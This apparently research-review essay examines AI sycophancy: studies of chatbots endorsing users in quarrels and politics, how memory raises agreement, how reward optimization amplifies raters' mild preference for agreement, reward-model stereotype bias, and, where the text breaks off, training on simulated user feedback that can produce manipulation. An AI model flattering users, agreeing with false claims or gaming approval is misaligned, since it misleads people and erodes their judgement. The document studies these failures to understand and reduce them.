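A chatbot can side with its user even on questions that have no factual answer. Suppose Paul walked out of his sister's birthday dinner after she called his views on immigration ignorant, and he asks a chatbot whether he overreacted. His sister isn't there to give her side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for a model's general affirmation of its user, including the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A chatbot can affirm Paul in this way even while disagreeing with what he says, for example by telling him he did what was right for him after he admits he was probably wrong.

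### How often models endorse what users did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 prompts. The prompts were 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions (such as faking a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

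For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o labelled each reply. The endorsement rate is *A*/(*A* + *N*), where *A* is the number of replies that explicitly endorse the user's action and *N* is the number that explicitly do not. The rate excludes replies without a clear position. If 26 of 100 replies endorse the action, 4 criticize it and 70 help without taking a position, the rate is 26/30, or 87%, although only 26% of all replies endorsed the action.

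The median model took a clear position in 885 of its replies to the advice requests, or 29%. Cheng and colleagues left out the rest because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. Across all replies, two of the smaller models explicitly endorsed users less often than people did, while the other nine still did so more often.

The human baseline for the advice requests came from earlier studies, which had paired each request with either a highly rated Reddit comment or a professional advice columnist's reply. By the same measure, these people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate is given as 49% higher in the article's abstract and 48% higher in its main text. These are percentage points, so the models' average was about 87%. A 49% increase on 39% would be only 58%. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model far exceeded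 the human rate.

The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human baseline is 0% by design. The models cleared the author in 51% of cases. One author had left bags of trash hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human commenter said visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable". An individual reader would also disagree with some of the forum's verdicts, so the 51% overstates the gap between a model and a typical person. The models endorsed 47% of the statements about harmful actions, which had no human replies for comparison.

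### Which humans to compare with

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, is a letter about these baselines published in *Science* in July 2026. Its main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that popular comments and expert replies may not represent how people talk to each other in real life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic. A friend who has to see Paul again next week may well tell him he was right to leave. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

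Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI system to play. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, so no single baseline fits perfectly. The researchers had chosen people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as neutral. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether a comparison with friends and relatives would narrow the gap.

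Given Meng's objection, the claim that AI is more sycophantic than humans applies only to a comparison with strangers. The objection doesn't make the models' advice any better, since someone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion gains little if it behaves like a loyal friend.

Researchers can also test whether a chatbot sides with the user by describing the same conflict to it from each person's point of view, which requires no human baseline. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 conflicts. In 24.6% of them, the model cleared each person when given that person's side. Not all of these results are errors, since some conflicts are nobody's fault.

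### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants to test how this kind of advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The endorsing version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do without such instructions.

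Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. They also rated the advice and its source. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings between endorsing and critical advice, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Own conflict |
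|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given endorsing advice. The endorsing model's advice rarely included how the other person might see things, which may partly explain these results.

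The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of each difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. If people who talked to nobody would rate their own rightness at 5, a one-point difference could mean that endorsement raised the rating to 6, that criticism lowered it to 4, or that each moved it by part of a point. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as endorsement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes studies that compare an agreeing AI with an impartial one, and two of those studies also include an AI that challenges the user.

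In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. Labeling the adviser as an AI would therefore offer little protection.

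Participants who saw their adviser as more objective reacted more strongly to the endorsement. But the researchers did not assign this impression at random, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

### More certain and slightly more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, involving 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views and to question others', and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration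 and healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme, compared with a control group. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points, which researchers would have missed if they had asked only about support.

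GPT-4o without instructions did not make users' political opinions significantly more extreme, though the researchers had predicted it would. The high rates at which chatbots endorse users who ask for personal advice therefore don't show that an ordinary chatbot makes political opinions more extreme. The results for the instructed chatbot show what could happen if developers or users made a model more agreeable.

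In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. The chatbots either agreed or disagreed with the user, with or without supplying facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one, but without facts there was no difference. How much people enjoyed the chatbot depended on validation rather than facts.

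This fits the conspiracy dialogues, in which evidence was the main reason beliefs weakened, although here a one-sided choice of facts strengthened them. It also means that users may enjoy one part of a reply while another part changes their views. If a developer selected replies for enjoyment, the model might praise users without much effect on their politics, unless it also backed up its agreement with evidence.

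### When a chatbot knows its user

In most tests of sycophancy, the user states an opinion or describes a quarrel, and the model has no other information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when they also have the user's past conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then compared several models' answers to the same prompts with and without these conversations as background.

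The first test used ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models received either no background, a student's actual conversations, or a short memory profile that another prompt had extracted from those conversations. The last two columns of the table show the estimated change in percentage points.

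| Model | Sycophantic replies, no background | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The memory profile contained less information than the conversations it came from, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the conversations did not. Sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the context with machine-written conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. How well a model understood a student's personality made no difference.

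Such knowledge did matter in the second test, which was about politics. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration, taxes and abortion. Each student saw two answers side by side, one written with their conversations as background and one without, and rated how similar each was to their own views from 1 to 4. The models also guessed the students' politics from the conversations, and the students rated the guesses from very inaccurate (−2) to very accurate (+2), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Claude's guesses were rated at least somewhat accurate by 45% of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 71%.

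When a model could infer nothing about a student's politics, adding the conversations made no significant difference. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with answers 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, which adds up to 0.40 and 0.24 points between no inference and a very accurate one. Neither being a man nor being liberal predicted the change on its own, but with 38 participants the study could have missed moderate effects of gender or ideology. The researchers also didn't control how much information a model had about each student, so students who talked about politics may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

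A chatbot can be sycophantic by tailoring its explanations to opinions it has inferred. A campaign's conclusion is fixed, so what it knows about Ana and Paul affects only its argument. A chatbot explaining an immigration policy has no fixed conclusion, so what it knows about them can also affect which parts of the policy they hear about. If it has inferred their opinions from earlier conversations, it might tell Ana about the policy's new work visa and Paul about its stricter border checks. Both explanations could be accurate, and neither user would have stated an opinion for the chatbot to agree with when asking about the policy.

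It also suggests why demographic data may be a poor guide to how much a chatbot will mirror someone. Three letters to his MP that a chatbot helped Paul write are better evidence of his politics than his age is. Commercial chatbots may behave differently from the models in this experiment, because researchers could not access their memory features through the developers' programming interfaces.

### Accuracy and approval

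Naveed and Fain compared how reliable an assistant was with how much people liked it. They gave instructions to three versions of GPT-5.4-mini and none to a fourth, the baseline. They told the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. They told the softly sycophantic version to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even if that meant being inaccurate.

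All four versions answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, but their instructions affected how readily they gave way when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the softly sycophantic version on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. Its average ratings were still above the midpoint, at about 3.7. But a developer who chose a version by these ratings would discard the most accurate one.

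However, neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of the three ratings. The baseline may already have been agreeable enough. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, while a model that ignored those views would agree about half the time. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small preference for even more agreement.

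Opinions changed in 36% to 39% of discussions in all four groups, so the objective version did not change people's minds more often. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although this difference became less certain once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the softly sycophantic version, but the final emails were of similar quality. The emails may have been too easy to write for better criticism to make much difference.

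Naveed and Fain caution that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could close much of the gap in approval by making that version more tactful.

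### When people object to agreement

People do not always prefer agreement. In the experiments on quarrels and politics, they preferred a chatbot that supported them to one told to oppose them. These results are weak evidence of how they would compare an agreeable chatbot with one that supported them on some points and corrected them on others. The objective version in the last experiment came closest to that alternative, and its lower ratings suggest that people prefer a supportive chatbot even when the other one isn't adversarial.

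A chatbot's agreement can be appealing because it looks like evidence. Suppose Paul thinks there is a 60% chance that immigration doubled, and assumes that a chatbot would say "yes" 80% of the time if it had and 20% of the time if it had not. A "yes" should then multiply his odds by 4 (80/20), from 1.5 to 1 up to 6 to 1, making him 86% sure. But if the chatbot says "yes" to whatever its users suggest, it is equally likely to say so whether or not immigration doubled, and Paul should still be 60% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a user who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming response, and so is one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

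Paul can avoid this mistake only if he knows that the chatbot would have agreed with anything, but most users see just one answer. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In the conversations about real quarrels, similar shares of people spontaneously described the endorsing model (7%) and the critical model (8%) as objective. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a more sycophantic chatbot made people nearly 0.2 standard deviations more certain but no more accurate.

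People can see the pattern more easily when they compare answers. Students in the study by Jain and colleagues saw two political answers side by side, and in about half of the pairs they rated one as closer to their views. Some ordinary users make similar comparisons themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users called its feedback meaningless once they realized it would validate any position. Some lost motivation and began to doubt their own work when they found their confidence rested on flattery. Others, including people who used the chatbot for emotional support, valued the validation.

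Users also object to obvious flattery, as they did in 2025 to an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI then withdrew. Such objections give developers a reason to avoid conspicuous praise, but they offer less protection against a chatbot that agrees in measured language and backs this up with well-chosen facts, since users have little reason to suspect it.

### Quarrels and policies, but not prejudice

None of the studies by Cheng, Jain, Rathje, or Naveed and their colleagues tested whether chatbots agree with prejudice towards a group, or how such agreement affects users. Two included immigration, but as a policy issue. Cheng and colleagues came closest, because their harmful statements included some classed as hate and harassment. These made up only about 0.3% of the statements, so the overall endorsement rate of 47% is almost no evidence of how often chatbots endorsed them.

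Sycophancy varies with the topic, so rates measured on other subjects are a poor substitute for rates measured on prejudice. Naveed and Fain designed two sycophantic assistants, and both agreed with users less often on political statements than on questions about philosophy or language technology. A model might be even more cautious about an openly racist remark, yet side with a user who describes a quarrel with an immigrant neighbour and leaves the prejudice unstated.

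Flattery could also strengthen prejudice even if the chatbot never mentions a group. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Cheng and colleagues cite older research by Uhlmann and Cohen on how believing in one's own objectivity affects discrimination in hiring. A manager whose chatbot keeps praising her judgement might trust her first impression of a job applicant more, including any part of it that comes from a stereotype. The chatbot experiments measured how participants saw themselves, but not how they judged members of other groups.

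## Why training on approval can amplify agreement

People who compare two chatbot answers often can't check which one is right, so they judge them partly by what they already believe. Economists described a similar problem in the news business long before developers trained chatbots on ratings. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) show that readers who are unsure how good a source is will think better of it when its reports match what they expected. This holds even for readers who follow the rules of probability exactly.

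Suppose Paul thinks there is an 80% chance that immigration rose last year, and he finds a website he doesn't know. He thinks the site is equally likely to be good, meaning it always reports the truth, or poor, meaning it reports a rise or a fall at random with equal probability. He therefore expects a good site to report a rise 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. If the site reports a rise, his estimate of the chance that it is good goes up from 50% to 62% (0.8/1.3). If it reports a fall, his estimate drops to 29% (0.2/0.7). Immigration actually fell in Paul's country, so he would trust a good site less after reading its accurate report. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance that immigration rose would trust the site more if it reported a fall and less if it reported a rise.

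A publisher that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its customers' beliefs, even if this leaves everyone in the market, including customers, worse off. Shrewd readers can partly correct for the slant. If Paul expects poor sites to confirm his belief 80% of the time, as often as good ones do, a confirming report won't improve his opinion of a site. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence. If official figures came out the next day, a correct report would raise Paul's estimate of the probability that the site is good to 0.67, and a wrong one would reduce it to zero, whatever he had believed about the subject beforehand.

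A person who rates chatbot answers usually has no official figures to check them against, so their choice reflects what they already believed as well as the quality of the answer. A reward model trained on many such choices will learn both.

### Early evidence from raters

Perez and colleagues (2022) gave language models multiple-choice questions from users who described themselves as holding a particular view, for example on politics or philosophy. Larger models more often chose the answer the user preferred. The researchers suspected that human feedback was partly to blame, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) later examined that feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

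"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had picked. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

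Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters had a mild preference for agreement, along with other, mostly sensible preferences.

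Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had not written the questions and could not look anything up, also chose the explained corrections over the endorsements less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

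Stronger optimization against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, the user credited a poem to the wrong poet, and the researchers counted how often the chatbot repeated the error. It did so less often when they chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but more often after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to produce Claude 2. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

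### How optimization multiplies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when optimization increases agreement. They first treat the reward as fixed and suppose that training finds the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the original model, known as the base model. The trained model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is then

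*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *p*₀(*y*) is the base model's probability, *r*(*y*) is the reward and β is the optimization pressure. *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training doesn't invent new answers in this picture. It makes the high-scoring ones more common and the low-scoring ones rarer.

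Suppose Paul tells a chatbot that immigration doubled, and 30% of the base model's answers agree with him while 70% correct him. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1.0 and correcting answers get 0.5. Each group's weight is its original share times exp(β × reward). At β = 1, the weights are 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.82 for agreeing answers and 0.7 × exp(0.5) = 1.15 for correcting ones, so the agreeing share rises to 0.82/1.97, or 41%. At β = 4, the weights are 16.4 and 5.2, and the agreeing share is 76%.

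In the usual formula for learning rewards, a gap of 0.5 means people choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. A modest preference among raters can therefore turn a model that usually corrects Paul into one that usually agrees with him. The effect depends heavily on how often the base model already agrees. The table applies the same rewards to the model above and to one that initially agrees only 1% of the time.

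| Optimization pressure | Agreeing share, starting from 30% | Agreeing share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| β = 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| β = 4 | 76% | 6.9% |

The general result uses a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. The change in the rate of agreement is

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

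with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Optimization therefore increases agreement with a false claim exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the rest. When *A* can only be 0 or 1, the covariance equals the agreeing share times the remaining share times the gap between the two average weights. In the example at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1.65) = 0.22, and dividing by *Z* = 1.97 gives the increase of 11 percentage points.

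Under weak pressure, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. In this example, the rise is roughly β × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, which is close to the exact figure.

Average rewards can mislead when the pressure, β, is strong, because the exponential gives extra weight to exceptional answers. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in twenty is superb and earns 3 and the others earn nothing. The average correction then earns 0.15. At β = 1, the agreeing share rises from 30% to 37%, as the averages suggest, but at β = 2 it falls to 13% because the superb corrections get most of the weight. Similarly, a few very appealing pieces of flattery could raise the agreeing share even if corrections earned more on average. A developer who measured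 only average rewards might not predict either result.

Best-of-*N* selection, which sends only the highest-scoring of *N* answers, follows a similar rule. Let *U* be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Agreement then changes by *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1)), so it rises when agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the chatbot corrects Paul only if all *N* draws are corrections. With four draws this happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the agreeing share is again 76%. Only the ranking matters, so the result would be the same if the rewards were 0.51 and 0.50. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, which makes selection less extreme.

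This may help explain the mixed results with Claude 2. The covariance depends on the base model's answers as well as the reward, and the two kinds of optimization started from different models. The same reward model could therefore reduce agreement in one case and increase it in the other.

### From biased choices to a biased reward

Raters' choices provide direct evidence of whether they like agreement only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, rather than two agreeing answers or two corrections.

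Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance gives 0, a 62% chance gives about 0.5, and a chance below half gives a negative number. They average the log-odds over all such pairs. If raters' choices fit the formula used to learn the reward, and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in mean reward. In that case, a positive average means weak optimization will increase agreement.

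The learned reward can favour correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so offensive that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Raters' strong dislike of a small class of agreeing answers can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for the rest.

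This guarantee is weaker in practice because human choices don't fit the formula perfectly. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap could be up to 0.22 smaller than the raters' average log-odds. An error that large could erase a bias of 0.1 but not a bias of 0.5.

Raters could favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They could also favour answers that match their own beliefs. Both motives can apply when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic chatbots than training on ratings from independent people.

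Collecting prompts from people on both sides of an issue wouldn't remove this kind of bias. If Paul prefers to hear that immigration doubled and Ana prefers to hear that it collapsed, their ratings favour neither claim overall, but the reward model can still learn to score answers higher when they agree with the person asking.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user either added a wrong guess to a general knowledge question or challenged the chatbot's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user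 offered a tentative guess.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts. As the researchers selected from larger sets of answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They had measured the rewards on answers from a different model, so this was a fair test of the prediction. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version it started from.

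The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have scored well partly because of their encouraging tone, and the analysis did not control for tone or length. The reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), though the larger ones did no better. Some of the supposed errors were harmless, as when a user asked the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

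### What newer ratings contain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined whether people choose agreeable answers, using three sets of human comparisons and an AI grader that took into account whether the user was right. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to capture differences in values.

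| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, more minus less (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Same difference for inappropriate agreement (points) | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often. But much of this difference came from cases where the user was right, and it nearly disappeared when the agreement was inappropriate. The preferred answers were also less likely to attack a valid claim. These results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters like flattery.

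However, these averages combine datasets with very different results. When a user made an invalid moral claim or an invalid claim about other people, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts, so its large margin fits the conjecture about people who rate their own conversations. But comparing the datasets doesn't test that conjecture, because they also differ in their subjects, instructions and raters.

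A small bias in the ratings could still matter once optimization amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn to associate agreement with reward and then agree with users who are wrong.

One possible remedy is to replace human raters with written rules, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this. But the rules can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

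The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed either these rules or rules for the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained for the opposite values. The gap grew with training; it was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that training can amplify a bias in written rules, but it didn't measure how often developers' rules have such a bias.

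### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false claims, a developer could subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if this is negative

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the example with Paul, λ is 0.5 at any pressure, so both kinds of answer score 0.5 and the agreeing share stays at 30%. Among all models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. Training still shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers within the agreeing group and within the correcting group.

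The penalty doesn't make the chatbot less sycophantic than it was before this stage of training, so 30% of the time, Paul would still hear that he was right. The penalty also requires a developer to know which claims are false and which answers endorse them. Automatic detectors will miss some answers that endorse a claim only through what they leave out. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the chatbot to agree in ways the detector doesn't catch.

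A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the practical version applies a single λ to all false claims. This keeps only the average rate of agreement from rising, so agreement on one subject could still go up if agreement on others went down enough. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before selecting the best of several answers.

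### What the argument needs before it applies to prejudice

The covariance result holds for any scorable feature of an answer, so *A* could mark content that fits a prejudice instead of agreement with a false claim. The covariance could then have the opposite sign.

To draw a conclusion about prejudice, researchers would need prompts from users who state or imply a prejudice, and a way to recognize replies that affirm or presuppose it. They would also need to know how often the base model gives such replies, because optimization can do little to reinforce them if they are very rare. Most importantly, they would need to measure whether those replies earn higher or lower rewards than the alternatives on these prompts.

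Openly prejudiced replies will probably earn lower rewards, because many raters dislike them and developers penalize them. For example, the reward model for Claude 2 combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. If these penalties are large enough, the covariance between open prejudice and reward is negative, and stronger optimization makes such replies rarer.

Penalties of this kind may not reduce milder forms of prejudice. Suppose Paul asks which districts to avoid now that immigrants have moved in. In a hypothetical base model, 5% of replies say outright that immigrants are criminals, 25% list districts without comment and 70% question the premise. These replies receive rewards of −2, 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. At β = 1, the open accusations shrink to 0.4% while the lists grow to 37%, and at β = 4 the lists reach 73%. By then the share of replies that accept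 Paul's premise has more than doubled from its, initial 30%, but an evaluator who counted only open accusations would conclude that training had removed the prejudice.

Reward models treat stereotypes differently depending on whom they concern. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences, one continuing a short context with a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Leading models tended to score the contradiction higher when the stereotype was about race or religion, and the stereotype higher when it was about gender or a profession. A single bias score could be near zero because these tendencies cancelled each other out.

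Reward models that score higher on standard benchmarks would not necessarily fix this. Across 24 models, a higher score on one such benchmark went with more avoidance of stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). In safety tests, four of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely did worse on discrimination than on any other category. Developers may have concentrated on the most notorious prejudices, though the study didn't examine how they trained the models.

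*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found stereotypes in seven older reward models too, but the stereotypes varied from model to model. One test question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, with "unknown" among the possible answers. Elle also compared the models' scores with answers to US opinion surveys. All seven models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others', and prompting them to take a particular group's perspective did not overcome their biases.

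None of these prompts came from a user who had expressed a prejudice, so they can show that a reward model favours a stereotype, but not whether it favours the stereotype more when the user believes it. A reward model that favours a stereotype regardless of the user would push a chatbot to repeat it to everyone, including people who had never believed it.

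## Training models on the reactions of simulated audiences

A developer can also train a model on the reactions of the people it writes for, such as users' thumbs-ups, customers' purchases or voters' choices. Testing this on real people would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, since the model might, for example, learn to encourage someone's gambling. Researchers have therefore used simulated audiences, in which language models play the users, customers or voters. These experiments can show how a model changes if its audience reacts in a certain way, but not whether real people react that way.

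### Political questions and simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They built four kinds of conversation, in which users asked political questions, told a therapy chatbot about a bad habit, wanted advice on trying something risky, or tried to book a ticket through a tool that always failed.

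In each round of training, the chatbot answered a fresh set of users, and another language model (usually the original Llama-3-8B) rated the answers from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. They adjusted the chatbot to make answers like the thumbs-ups more likely and answers like the thumbs-downs less likely, then used the adjusted chatbot in the next round.

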